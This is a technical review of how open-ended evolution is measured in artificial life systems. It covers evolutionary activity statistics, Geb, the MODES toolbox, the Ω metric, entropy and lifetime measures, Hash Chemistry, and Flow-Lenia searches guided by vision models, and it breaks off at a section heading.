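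For the biosphere, Bedau and colleagues used two databases that record when families of organisms first and last appear as fossils. M. J. Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms, and J. J. Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. From the Cambrian period onwards, diversity kept growing despite mass extinctions, new activity stayed positive and mean activity levelled off. This put the biosphere in class 3. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) had already compared the fossil record with two other simulated worlds, neither of which had shown the same strong growth.

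The 1998 comparison tracks genotypes in Echo but taxonomic families in the fossil record, and it uses a neutral shadow only for Echo. Bedau and colleagues argue that the fossil record does not need one, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving any fossils. They also acknowledge a sampling bias called the "pull of the present", which means that more fossils are available for study from recent periods than from older ones. This bias makes diversity appear to grow faster than it did, and growth in diversity is the statistic that separates the biosphere from Echo.

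### Maley's toy models

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system belonged to class 3. Maley responded in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) with four models that he made as simple as possible. Each has a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and each species is a string of 32 bits. Life starts in one cell and spreads, and the program stops before the grid is full.

| Model | Rule | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
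|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmodel 1 | species mutate and spread into empty cells, without selection | grows | none beyond chance | same as in the shadow |
| Urmodel 2 | the species least like its neighbours wins the cell | grows | sinks towards zero | grows |
| Urmodel 3 | parasites compete to match the bits of unchanging hosts | grows | positive and rising, but below the shadow's | grows |
| Urmodel 4 | hosts also evolve, away from their parasites | grows | positive and above the shadow's | bounded, below the shadow's |

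Maley classified Urmodels 3 and 4 as unbounded, like the biosphere, but added that "no one would be satisfied" with Urmodel 3 as an example of open-ended evolution. Its niches are built into the grid, and nothing it produces could surprise anyone. He concluded that a better test should require organisms to create niches for one another, and should include growth in complexity once someone had a usable measure of it.

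In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon disputes that these models pass. He points out that Urmodel 3 has less new activity than its shadow, with no reason to expect more later, and that Urmodel 4 has lower mean activity than its shadow. He also objects that Maley examined both models only while they were filling their grids. Maley had defended this choice by arguing that life on Earth is probably still in its growth phase too, since most of the sunlight reaching the planet goes unused. But growth in Maley's models has a much nearer limit, because a grid of 65,536 cells can hold at most 65,536 species of one kind.

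Urmodel 4 also shows a weakness in counting ages. When a new defence spreads among the hosts, parasites soon evolve to overcome it, and the defence becomes a burden. Useful components may then die younger than random ones. Maley proposed counting components that reach many copies while they are still young. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of patterns in a continuous cellular automaton, uses a similar statistic. A component's counter rises only when its share of the population grows, so persistence alone does not raise it.

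### Geb and the repaired test

In 2001 Channon reported that his system, Geb, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. Geb's world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose edges wrap around, with at most one agent per square. Each agent has a neural network that grows according to rules in its genes and takes its inputs from the outputs of nearby agents. An agent can turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front or kill it. All selection comes from what agents do to one another, with no fitness function.

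Channon used active genes, the rules that an agent's development uses, as components. Whole genotypes would have worked badly because many mutations in Geb have no effect but would still have counted as new components. In a typical run of six million steps, with more than 580 million births, total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded because Geb limits the population and the size of each network. The table of classes has no row for this combination, although Bedau and colleagues mention it in a footnote. Channon therefore divided class 3 into systems with unbounded diversity (3a), unbounded mean activity (3b) or both (3c), and placed Geb in 3b.

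Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reports that the first dominant species always consisted of agents that turned in circles while trying to kill and mate, and whose signals kept their neighbours moving. Sometimes "rebels" evolved that picked up these signals and turned to face the circling agents.

After Geb had passed, Channon looked for faults in the test. One was its use of the mean. Suppose a world always contains ten genes, nine of them about five steps old and the tenth present from the start. The mean age is about 105 after 1,000 steps and about 205 after 2,000, so mean activity grows without bound, although nine of the ten genes are always soon replaced. The median age stays at about five. Channon therefore proposed requiring unbounded growth in median activity. Geb did not clearly meet that standard in 2001, because its median activity appeared bounded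 after he subtracted the shadow's.

He did not trust that result either, because the shadow had drifted. After millions of steps of random selection, its population no longer resembled the real one and could not show what chance would have done to the real one. In the revised test, the program takes a snapshot every 1,000 steps and then resets the shadow to a copy of the real population. At the next snapshot it compares the two for each component:

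| Present in the real run | Present in the shadow | Change in the component's counter |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | +1 |
| no | yes | −1 |
| yes | yes | 0 |
| no | no | 0 |

If a component doesn't affect survival, its counter is as likely to gain a point as to lose one, so it drifts around zero. The most negative counter in a run therefore indicates how far a counter can move by chance, and the same distance above zero is the threshold for adaptive value. No counter in Geb fell below −30, so Channon set the threshold at 30.

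Geb passed the revised test, with unbounded median activity and positive new activity in a typical run. In three of the 20 runs the population effectively died out, and in two others the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population size and expects larger populations to avoid them.

Stout and Spector tried to produce false positives in the test with clearly unlifelike systems, including populations under pure genetic drift and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals. None of their systems reached the unbounded class. They attributed this largely to the comparison of individual components, which cancels spurious results caused by drift in the shadow.

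### Channon's procedure for Tokyo type 1

In 2024 Channon combined these methods into a five-step procedure to test for Tokyo type 1, the continuing production of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The procedure stops if a system fails any of the tests.

1. Calculate total activity from the raw counters and stop if it levels off. This step needs no shadow, so it is cheap. Among self-contained systems, only the biosphere, Geb and a computational ecosystem by Pichler had passed it.
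2. Build a shadow, reset it after every snapshot and calculate the corrected statistics.
3. Check that new activity stays positive and that corrected total and median activity both keep growing. Only Geb had passed.
4. Check whether complexity keeps rising from run to run when the experimenter raises physical limits such as population size or memory. Channon measures complexity as the number of different components in one individual.
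5. Measure how fast complexity rises with those limits.

Channon rejects the simpler persistence filter of the MODES toolbox, another set of measures, as a replacement for the shadow, because a component can persist without being useful. A similar objection may apply to *Genesis* (2026), which calls a run "sustained" if at least a tenth of genome edits typically last more than 500 generations. That cut-off is fixed rather than derived from a comparison with random selection. None of the experiments in *Genesis* has met its stricter criterion for open-ended growth, which is a continuing rise in the compressed size of the organisms' expressed traits.

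Step 4 replaces unbounded growth, which no finite run can prove, with indefinite scalability, a weaker property that Channon takes from David Ackley. An experimenter can show that complexity reaches a ceiling and that raising the physical limits has raised the ceiling every time so far. Any claim should therefore state how far the experimenter raised the limits.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon varied the length of the world from 10 to 80 squares and the maximum number of neurons per network from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. Raising only one of these limits eventually stopped increasing the number of active genes in the most complex agent. Raising both together kept increasing it, but only logarithmically, by about two genes for each doubling of both limits.

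At that rate, a world 80 million squares long, with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, would produce agents with about 53 active genes. The roundworm *C. elegans* has roughly 20,000 genes. Channon notes that Earth has far more bacteria and archaea than this, around 5 × 10³⁰ cells, so his result need not conflict with the history of life. But his formula gives only about 100 genes for a population of that size. He calls achieving faster growth in complexity a grand challenge for the field.

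### The Tree of Life Simulation

In 2026, De Pinho and Sinapayen applied the first three steps of the procedure to their Tree of Life Simulation. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, clone themselves with mutations and eat agents that their sensors can detect. De Pinho and Sinapayen counted each value of an inherited trait as a gene, so "speed 3" and "speed 4" are different components.

| Step | Statistic | Result in 20 runs |
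|---|---|---|
| 1 | raw total activity | grew in 8, levelled off in 4, unclear in 8 |
| 3 | corrected total activity | bounded in all 20 |
| 3 | corrected median activity | bounded in all 20 |
| 3 | new activity | mostly zero in all 20 |

The simulation therefore partly passed step 1 and failed step 3. The corrected total and median fell below zero. A gene's counter can be negative only if the gene disappeared from the real run but survived in the shadow more often than the reverse. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection preserves more diversity in their world than natural selection.

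Their choice of components may have contributed to the failure. A trait value such as "speed 3" can vanish and return through a single mutation, so its survival is weak evidence about any particular innovation. The list of genes also leaves out the sensors, which determine what an agent can eat, so the test would not directly detect an improvement in them. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest repeating the test with individuals or species as components.

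Bedau and colleagues warned that a system can belong to one class at the level of genes and another at the level of bodies or behaviour. They acknowledged that counters cannot directly detect a new kind of component, a limitation they called the "emergence problem", but expected large innovations to leave traces at other levels. For example, counters for cell types would show a burst of activity when multicellular life appeared. This partly answers the objection that an open-ended system will outgrow any fixed measure, but only if someone is already counting at a level the innovation affects.

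### Hash Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama began Hash Chemistry, a family of models intended to produce growing complexity with very simple rules. A hash function, which turns any input into an apparently random number, scores structures of any size. Higher-scoring structures replace lower-scoring ones. The number of possible structures grows enormously with their size, so a larger structure with a higher score is nearly always possible.

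*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the family of models and extends the latest one. In this model, a structure is a connected group of occupied cells on a grid, and each cell has one of 1,000 types. The program picks two occupied cells at random, finds the structures they belong to and copies the higher-scoring structure over the other, with occasional mutations. Horiguchi and Sayama measured complexity by the number of cells in a structure, and novelty by the number of different patterns that had replicated so far. Neither measure uses ages or a shadow.

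One set of experiments, with 30 runs per setting on a 100 by 100 grid of cells, varied how structures compete. Restricting competition to nearby structures produced larger replicators. The experiments also varied how many contests depended on the particular pair of opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors. The number of different patterns was highest when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, structures stayed small.

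They also ran the original rules on larger grids for 20,000 steps, with ten runs per size:

| Length of grid side | Average structure size (cells) | Largest structure (cells, average over runs) | Runs with runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 320 | 1,855 | 34,111 | 5 |
| 400 | 2,657 | 74,601 | 7 |

On small grids, structures stayed at two or three cells while the number of different patterns kept rising. New patterns can keep appearing for a very long time under these conditions, because 1,000 cell types allow about 20 billion different three-cell patterns. The experiments varied the mutation rate, the death rate and the edges of the grid, but did not replace selection with random choice, so they do not show how many of the new patterns mutation alone would have produced.

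Runaway growth happens because the program picks cells rather than structures, so a large structure enters more contests and gets copied more often. On small grids, the edges cut off a growing structure before it can dominate. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, 29 of 30 runs had runaway growth, even on the smallest grids. The dominant structure then covered about 65% of the grid, whatever the grid's size.

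The largest structures in this model grow in proportion to the area of the world, so the model would far outperform Geb if size counted as complexity. But their size reflects an advantage in sampling, and in the larger worlds average scores tended to fall as average size rose. Horiguchi and Sayama describe size as a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity.

Finite runs can also mislead observers about runaway growth. On grids between 320 and 400 cells long, some runs started growing early, while others stayed compact for thousands of steps first. An observer who stopped a late run too soon would have concluded that it had settled, and one who watched only the growth phase could have missed the ceiling at 65% of the grid.

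## Entropy and residence time of what persists

Shadow runs are difficult to build in many simulated worlds, because the experimenter must find every event in which selection acts. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simpler filter that needs only a record of who descended from whom. MODES stands for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems. The toolbox scores change, novelty, complexity and ecology separately, because Dolson and colleagues regard open-endedness as a matter of degree.

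### The MODES toolbox

At a chosen generation, the program gives every organism a lineage label, which its offspring inherit. After t generations, it checks which labels remain. Only components whose descendants are still alive count towards the scores, so each result is delayed by t generations.

Harmful mutants die out quickly, so a short wait removes them, but neutral mutants can survive much longer by luck. In a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms without selection, the descendants of one individual take a median of 2N generations to replace all others, and sometimes far longer. Selection shortens this time. Dolson and colleagues usually set the wait, t, equal to the population size, which still lets some neutral lineages through.

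When the components are genotypes, the program also reduces each genome to its meaningful sites. It deletes or blanks one site at a time and keeps those whose loss lowers fitness, so genomes that differ only at the other sites count as the same. This method misses sites that back each other up, because the organism can lose either one without harm, and so a fragile genome can appear more complex than a robust one.

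The program then calculates four scores from the survivors:

- Change is the number of components that were not among the survivors at the previous snapshot.
- Novelty is the number that were not among the survivors at any earlier snapshot.
- Complexity is the largest number of meaningful sites in any one component.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the surviving components' shares.

In this example, two genotypes pass the filter at each snapshot.

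| Snapshot | Survivors and shares | Change | Novelty | Ecology (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 50%, B 50% | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | B 90%, C 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | A 50%, C 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The return of A at snapshot 3 counts as change but not as novelty. Ecology is higher when there are more types or their shares are more even. It doesn't measure how much the types differ, so two almost identical genotypes with equal shares also score 1 bit.

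Dolson and colleagues first tested the scores on NK landscapes, a standard model in which an organism is a string of N bits and each bit's effect on fitness depends on its own value and on the next K bits. (This K is not the number of inputs in a Boolean network.) The baseline had 20 bits, K = 3, a population of 200 and a mutation rate of 5% per bit. Eight variants changed the landscape, the mutation rate, the population size or the form of selection.

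In the baseline, change fell almost to zero, novelty stopped in all but one run, and complexity reached its ceiling of 20. The effect sizes below are differences from the baseline mean, divided by the baseline's standard deviation. Penalising similarity between organisms raised change (0.63) and was the only variant to raise ecology (0.91). It did not raise novelty, presumably because the population kept returning to genotypes it had already found.

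Doubling the mutation rate was the only change that sustained novelty (0.3), but it sharply reduced complexity (−2.6). Dolson and colleagues explain that frequent mutation allows drift to keep new lineages alive longer than the filter's waiting time. At least part of this novelty was therefore due to chance, which a shadow run is meant to subtract. The complexity score is also crude. An organism on a low fitness peak can score 20, the same as one on the highest peak, because changing any of its bits lowers its fitness.

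The second test used Avida's self-replicating programs, with populations of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and 30 runs per condition. In an environment where programs could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off. In the other environment, programs earned processor time by computing logic functions, and complexity kept rising. Change and novelty declined slowly as useful mutations became harder to find. Their curves were almost the same, so Avida rarely returned to old genotypes. Ecology stayed low, as expected, because each environment had only one niche.

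When each hallmark has its own score, an experimenter can remove one feature of a world and see which scores fall. Soros did this with an early version of the framework in Chromaria, a world where coloured agents must find a place matching their colours before they can reproduce. She removed three features: this requirement, the way new kinds of agent create new places for others, and the agents' control over their own interactions. Change and novelty depended on all three.

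### Ω: cycle length and residence time

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, which López-Díaz and colleagues published in December 2025 and later revised, objects that some MODES metrics make sense only in Avida. The tests on NK landscapes suggest otherwise. But MODES does need organisms with descendants, whereas the metric that López-Díaz and colleagues propose, Ω, needs only a sequence of states. If a system runs for T steps and visits m attractors,

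Ω(T) = (1/T²) Σ dⱼkⱼ,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to m, kⱼ is the number of states in attractor j, and dⱼ is its residence time, the number of steps the system stays there. These examples show how the score depends on the length of the run:

| Behaviour | Ω after 1,000 steps | Ω after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| one cycle of 10 states throughout | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| pure noise, with each state counted as a one-state attractor that lasts one step | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
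| ten cycles in succession, each lasting a tenth of the run and repeating twice | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Dividing the sum by T gives the average cycle length, weighted by the time spent in each cycle. Dividing by T again gives Ω, which expresses that average as a fraction of the run's length. A system stuck in one attractor has a fixed cycle length, and noise never settles into a cycle, so Ω approaches zero for both as the run gets longer. Ω stays above zero only if cycle lengths keep growing in proportion to the run. Cycle lengths in a network of N nodes cannot grow forever, because the network has only 2ᴺ states. López-Díaz and colleagues therefore present Ω as a diagnostic for finite runs, not a test of endless novelty.

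Ω does not increase with variety alone. In a run of 1,000 steps, ten different cycles of 50 states score 0.05, the same as a single cycle of 50 states. The measured score can never exceed 1, because a run of T steps cannot reveal a cycle longer than T and the residence times add up to at most T. López-Díaz and colleagues, however, state that Ω grows without limit as the number of attractors does.

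The program that finds the cycles also gives the wrong length for a cycle that the network leaves and later re-enters. When a state recurs, the program takes the cycle length to be the time since that state first appeared. It then counts the residence time until the network reaches a state it has never visited. Suppose a network alternates between two states for 1,000 steps, passes through new states for another 1,000, and returns to the original pair. The program assigns the second visit a cycle length of about 2,000 instead of 2.

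### Which Boolean networks score highest

López-Díaz and colleagues simulated networks of 100 nodes for a million steps each. They varied the average number of inputs per node, K, from 1.1 to 4.5 in steps of 0.2, with 1,000 networks per setting. They compared ordinary networks with five modified kinds under two conditions. In the first, all nodes updated together and most had similar numbers of inputs. In the second, a random set of nodes updated at each step, and the number of inputs varied widely from node to node.

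| Mechanism | What it does | Ω with simultaneous updating | Ω with random updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | applies fixed rules | near zero | near zero |
| Context switching | switches at random between two sets of rules | highest at low to medium K | near zero |
| Modal rules | makes some outputs depend on whether any, or all, of certain other nodes are on | highest at high K | highest at high K |
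| Contradictory rules | marks some outputs as contradictory and resolves them by majority | below the leaders | raised around K = 2.3 |
| Quantum-inspired rules | decides some outputs by coin toss and makes some nodes copy a partner | below the leaders | best at very low K |
| Rule mutation | flips outputs at random when the network reads them | poor | poor |

López-Díaz and colleagues attribute the collapse of context switching to the random choice of which nodes to update, which breaks up long cycles. The network soon reaches a fixed point or a very short cycle, and changing the rules only moves it to another such state. They add that updating nodes one after another in a fixed order can preserve or even lengthen long cycles. However, the two conditions also differ in how inputs are distributed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the updating method.

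The high scores for context switching may also be partly an artefact. A network that switches back to earlier rules can re-enter an old cycle, and the program then overestimates that cycle's length. López-Díaz and colleagues chose each mechanism's parameters to maximise its Ω across all values of K, so the table compares best cases. The experiment does not test undecidability, although they describe the successful mechanisms as "undecidability-adjacent". A network with 100 nodes has finitely many states, so its behaviour is decidable in principle.

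Ω was also compared with three simpler measures (the fraction of unique states, the average entropy of the nodes, and compressibility) in elementary cellular automata and published Boolean models of gene regulation. Runs with many new or noisy states could still have a low Ω, while runs with moderate novelty scored higher if they returned to structured cycles. The gene models scored close to the minimum.

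Among the automata, rule 54, from Wolfram's class 4, had the highest average score. Rule 110, from the same class, scored lower because its entire row seldom repeated exactly within the run. Rules 90 and 150 only add neighbouring cells modulo 2, but they also scored highly because on a finite ring they return exactly to earlier states after long periods. Ω therefore responds to exact repetition of the whole state and can miss a small structure that persists while its surroundings change.

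López-Díaz and Gershenson, who helped develop the metric, have since defined open-endedness in *A Matter of Time* (2026) as requiring a system to rebuild the variables that determine its future viability. The network experiment cannot capture this because it fixes all 100 variables in advance.

### Unequal lifetimes lower entropy

A population's entropy can fall simply because some things last longer than others. *How Information Evolves* (Adler, 2026) simulates a population of strings built from the letters A, B and C. Each generation, the program adds five single letters, joins 100 random pairs of strings, and removes strings whose lifetimes have ended. ABCABA lasts 100 generations, ABA and ABC last 50, AB and BC last 30, and every other string lasts one. In the control, all strings last one generation.

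With unequal lifetimes, the population's entropy fell from about 6 bits to about 4. It fluctuated along the way because long-lived strings that formed together also expired together. When the program recombined parts of two strings instead of joining them whole, entropy fell to about 3 bits, while the number of different strings rose almost to the control's level. Most of these strings were rare, so they added little to the entropy.

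Differences in lifetime alone can have this effect. Suppose eight kinds of string form equally often. If they all last one generation, their shares are equal and the entropy is 3 bits. If one kind lasts 50 generations instead, it makes up 50 of every 57 strings, and the entropy falls to about 0.9 bits without any new kind appearing or any strings needing to interact.

Adler treats the fall in entropy as a sign of selection, whereas in the MODES ecology score, high entropy counts as a sign of a rich ecosystem. Both readings can be reasonable, since selection can spread one successful type or maintain many. But a rise or fall in entropy does not show whether a system keeps producing new things.

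Adler also ran a chemical version, which combined simple molecular fragments for 1,000 generations. The program estimated each molecule's lifetime from features such as its size and rings. Entropy rose for the first 100 to 200 generations, when the population contained more than 200 compounds, and then declined. By the end, about 50 compounds remained, and one made up 54% of the population.

Adler nevertheless described the dynamics as open-ended, partly because the share of "novel" compounds stayed above 80%. "Novel" here means only that a compound was not among the starting fragments. A molecule that first formed in generation 200 and then took over would still count as novel in generation 1,000, whereas the MODES novelty score would count it only once.

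Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, concludes more narrowly that the fall in entropy in the string simulation shows selection but does not by itself demonstrate open-ended evolution. Stronger evidence would include continuing structural novelty and turnover that never settles on a final set of structures. The structures would also have to change how later ones form or persist. In the string simulation, the table of lifetimes determines from the start which strings have an advantage.

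### Information multiplied by lifespan

Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, scores individual entities instead of populations. The score, "lifeness", multiplies the information needed to describe an entity by the time it lasts. It is meant to distinguish living things from stones, which last but are simple, and from large random fluctuations, which are complex but brief. Green algae, for example, are both complex and long-lived.

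Because entropy is multiplied by residence time, a simple entity can score as high as a complex one by lasting longer. An entity of 1,000 bits that lasts 10 seconds scores 10,000 bit-seconds, and so does one of 10 bits that lasts 1,000 seconds. A stone can therefore score higher than a living cell if it lasts long enough. A world containing one permanent, complex object would also gain lifeness every second without producing anything new.

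To apply the score, Martinez-Saito simulated 41 worlds of moving particles. The standard set-up had 256 particles of four kinds, which attracted or repelled one another. The forces did not have to be mutual, so one kind could be attracted to another that was repelled by it. An algorithm grouped the particles into nested elliptical clusters. At each step it tried merging two clusters or splitting one, and kept the change if it described the particles' positions better. The resulting tree gave each entity's information content and lifespan.

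Martinez-Saito reports preliminary evidence that lifeness is related to a world's distance from criticality, the point at which a system changes from one phase to another. This evidence is only loosely relevant to the edge of chaos, because the study used the range of the forces as a rough proxy for that distance.

The method also underestimates the lifespans of entities that replace their parts, because it typically counts a cluster that gains and loses members as several successive entities. Yet organisms last by replacing their parts. Tzelios and Bishop (2021), in *Patterns that persist*, note that about 98% of the atoms in a human body change every year. They contrast this with a banded agate that has kept its pattern for a billion years because its atoms have stayed in place.

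### Entropy production and the lifetime of patterns

Tzelios and Bishop asked how long a pattern can last when everything underlying it keeps changing. They studied systems that jump at random between a small number of states, leaving each one after one unit of time on average, which rules out persistence like the agate's. In these systems, information about the past can last much longer than one unit only if the jumps keep the system within a particular group of states.

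The most persistent system with 12 states has two groups of six. The system can leave a group only by passing through its six states in order. From the third state, for example, it moves forward with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls back. From the sixth, it escapes with probability 1/6. It takes about 900 time units to change groups, although it leaves each state after about one time unit.

This arrangement relies on jumps being more frequent in one direction than the other. At thermal equilibrium, every jump is as frequent as its reverse, so maintaining the imbalance requires a supply of energy. The rate of entropy production measures the imbalance and is zero at equilibrium. It is a physical rate of dissipation, unlike the Shannon entropy of a population.

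Tzelios and Bishop searched for the most persistent networks at settings ranging from equilibrium to completely one-way jumps. For networks of a given size, the longest lifetime rose steadily with the rate of entropy production. They conclude that this rate sets an upper limit on how long a pattern can last. The evidence is numerical and comes from small networks, so it is not a general proof.

Driving a system away from equilibrium can enormously lengthen its memory. According to approximate formulas, the longest memory of a system with N states lasts about N³/47 time units at equilibrium and about (N/2)! units when all jumps are one-way. For 100 states, that is about 21,000 units compared with 3 × 10⁶⁴.

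High entropy production does not guarantee a long-lasting pattern, because dissipation can also erase information about the past. More dissipation does not always allow a longer lifetime, either. As the jumps become completely one-way, entropy production grows without limit, but the number of states still caps the lifetime. The bound also assumes that individual states are short-lived, whereas an agate can keep its pattern without continuing to dissipate energy.

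Long-lasting patterns are rare if every possible network is equally likely. With 12 states, only about one system in 10²⁰ still carried at least 0.7 bits of information about its past after 15 time units. Physical constraints make them much more common. When Tzelios and Bishop represented 16 states by four binary variables and allowed only one variable to change at a time, the fraction of systems that took more than about 300 time units to lose their memory rose from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻¹².

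Tzelios and Bishop also used compression to look for persistent patterns in a real experiment. A rotating magnetic field drove microscopic particles around a circular track, where the particles formed moving clusters. Tzelios and Bishop filmed them for 70 minutes and compared the compressed size of the film with that of the same frames in random order. If earlier frames help to predict later ones, the original film compresses better. The difference shrank as the time between frames increased, and they found no evidence of patterns that outlasted the slow rotation of the field. The result depended heavily on the order in which they fed the pixels to the compressor. Their order kept pixels that were near each other in space and time close together, and with other orders almost all of the measured information disappeared.

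## Learned observers and measures used to steer a search

In most of the experiments so far, researchers ran a world first and measured it afterwards. They can also use a measure to choose which worlds to run. The researcher picks a family of worlds, such as all the rules of one kind of cellular automaton, and a program simulates some of them, scores them and uses the scores to choose the next ones. This lets researchers examine far more worlds than anyone could watch. It also makes flaws in the measure more serious, because a search tends to find worlds that score highly, including those that do so for the wrong reason.

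### A vision model as the observer

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP, a neural network trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images that people would describe in similar ways tend to get similar embeddings. The open-endedness score takes four steps:

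1. Draw the world as an image at several points in the run.
2. Compute the embedding of each image.
3. For each image, find the most similar earlier one and note the similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings.
4. Average these similarities. A lower average means a more open-ended world.

If the closest earlier matches have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, for example, the score is 0.85. In a world that alternates between two pictures, every picture after the first two exactly matches an earlier one, so the score approaches 1. Random static should also score close to 1, because one picture of static looks much like another, although each would be new in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

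Kumar and colleagues applied the score to "Life-like" cellular automata, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. That makes 18 cases and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, few enough to simulate them all. Conway's Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is only modest support for the score because about 13,000 rules did. The highest-scoring rules neither settled down nor exploded, and Kumar and colleagues describe them as lying on the edge of chaos. They judged this from the pictures and did not measure how fast small differences spread.

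They also picked a rule using raw pixels instead of CLIP. Its path through CLIP's embedding space converged, while the path of the rule picked with CLIP spread more widely than the Game of Life's. The comparison is biased towards CLIP because the paths are measured in CLIP's own embedding space.

In a separate search, Kumar and colleagues looked for sets of Lenia worlds and flocking simulations whose final images differed as much as possible. (Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life.) They ran the search with CLIP, then with DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, and then with raw pixels. The sets found with either network looked more varied to people than those found with pixels, with CLIP slightly ahead. They did not search these two families for open-endedness, because early experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain in them.

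The score depends on CLIP's measure of similarity, so a change of colour alone may count as new, but a new mechanism inside an organism does not count if the image stays the same. The method also embeds each image separately, so it can miss new kinds of movement.

CLIP does not learn during the run either, unlike the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition. Embeddings of equal length lie on a sphere, where only finitely many points can each be more than a given distance from all earlier ones. The average similarity therefore approaches 1 for every world in a long enough run. The score can rank worlds over a fixed number of images, but it cannot detect unending novelty.

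### Exploring Flow-Lenia with several measures at once

Evolution can also happen inside a Lenia world without any outside measure. Chan (2023), in *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, let patterns carry their own parameters, mutate and compete for space. His runs were diverse at first but gradually converged on fast-expanding patterns, even though the program penalised patterns that exploded. *Flow-Lenia* introduced a version of Lenia that conserves mass and attaches the rule's parameters to the matter, so species with different rules can share one world.

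Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, searched this version using three kinds of measure:

- **Evolutionary activity:** the sum of the squared increases in each parameter set's share of the mass.
- **Compression:** the size of an MP4 video of the run.
- **Multi-scale entropy:** how evenly matter is spread in the final state, at five resolutions.

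These give seven numbers per run, which are its coordinates in a seven-dimensional space. The program is designed to fill this space rather than maximise any of the numbers. After some random runs, it picks a random target point, finds the earlier run closest to it, mutates that run's parameters and simulates the result.

| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between runs | 0.874 | 0.476 |
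| Combinations reached, with each measure split into five ranges | 576 | 205 |

There are 5⁷ = 78,125 such combinations, though many may be impossible because the measures are related. The guided search was still finding new combinations when it ended.

The table uses the same seven numbers that guided the search, so it shows that the search covered more of its own space, not that the additional worlds were more interesting. Michel and colleagues judged that by watching videos. In some worlds one parameter set took over, in others matter kept merging and splitting chaotically, and in a few, large patterns seemed to feed on smaller ones. The worlds they found most interesting combined moderate values on several measures rather than having the highest value on any one. They connect this impression to the idea that complexity arises between order and chaos, but they did not locate that boundary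 in Flow-Lenia.

They then reran 40 of the worlds at six sizes and for seven durations, 1,680 runs in all. Total activity and total video size grew with world size and run length, but activity per unit of mass and video size per cell, both taken per time step, generally fell. The coarser entropies became nearly identical across worlds, so they no longer helped distinguish them.

Video size per cell and time step fell unevenly as runs got longer. Runs typically began with rapid change, settled into large, stable patterns that compressed well, and eventually broke up into fast, chaotic fragments. Among runs of equal length, a search that maximised video size would therefore favour chaotic worlds. In the largest worlds, some structures were bigger than a whole world of the original size, but even 320,000 steps may have been too few to show whether they last.

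### Multi-Scale Path Divergence

In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (June 2026), Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin object that scores from neural networks are black boxes with no connection to physical theories of complexity. They propose instead an explicit formula that measures how differently the parts of a world behave and how that difference varies over time.

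A part's behaviour is its local transition law, the probability distribution of the changes it undergoes. For a particle, this is the distribution of its displacements over a fixed time lag. For a cell in a cellular automaton, it is how often each neighbourhood occurs together with each next value. In Flow-Lenia, the program follows passive tracers that drift with the matter.

The calculation has three steps:

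1. Divide the run into time windows and estimate each part's transition law in each window.
2. Compare the laws of many pairs of parts and average the distances. Subtract the distance that would arise by chance if all parts followed the same law, and replace negative results with zero. This gives one heterogeneity value h per window.
3. Average the sequence of values over blocks of r = 1, 2, 4 and more windows, and compare each version with the next coarser one.

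The score is the average, over the block sizes r, of

‖h_r − h_2r‖² / (‖h_r‖² + η²),

where h_r is the sequence averaged over blocks of r windows, ‖·‖² is the sum of squares, and η is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Here are three sequences of four windows, ignoring η:

| Heterogeneity | Averaged in pairs | Averaged over all four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
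| 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Constant heterogeneity scores zero, however large it is. The single burst scores highest because it creates differences both between neighbouring windows and between the two halves of the run. The formula does not measure novelty, so a world that repeats the same uneven history forever can keep its score. It therefore measures one aspect of complex dynamics rather than open-endedness itself.

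Akhtyrchenko and colleagues first tried the measure on artificial particles whose behaviour they had designed. Stationary particles scored zero, and random motion and a single moving blob scored close to zero. Two groups moving at different, constant velocities also scored low, although they were highly heterogeneous. A blob that split into groups moving in different ways scored highest. When all particles changed velocity at the same moment, the score stayed low because the parts never differed much from one another. The measure can therefore miss a sudden change that affects the whole world.

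#### Three claims and their controls

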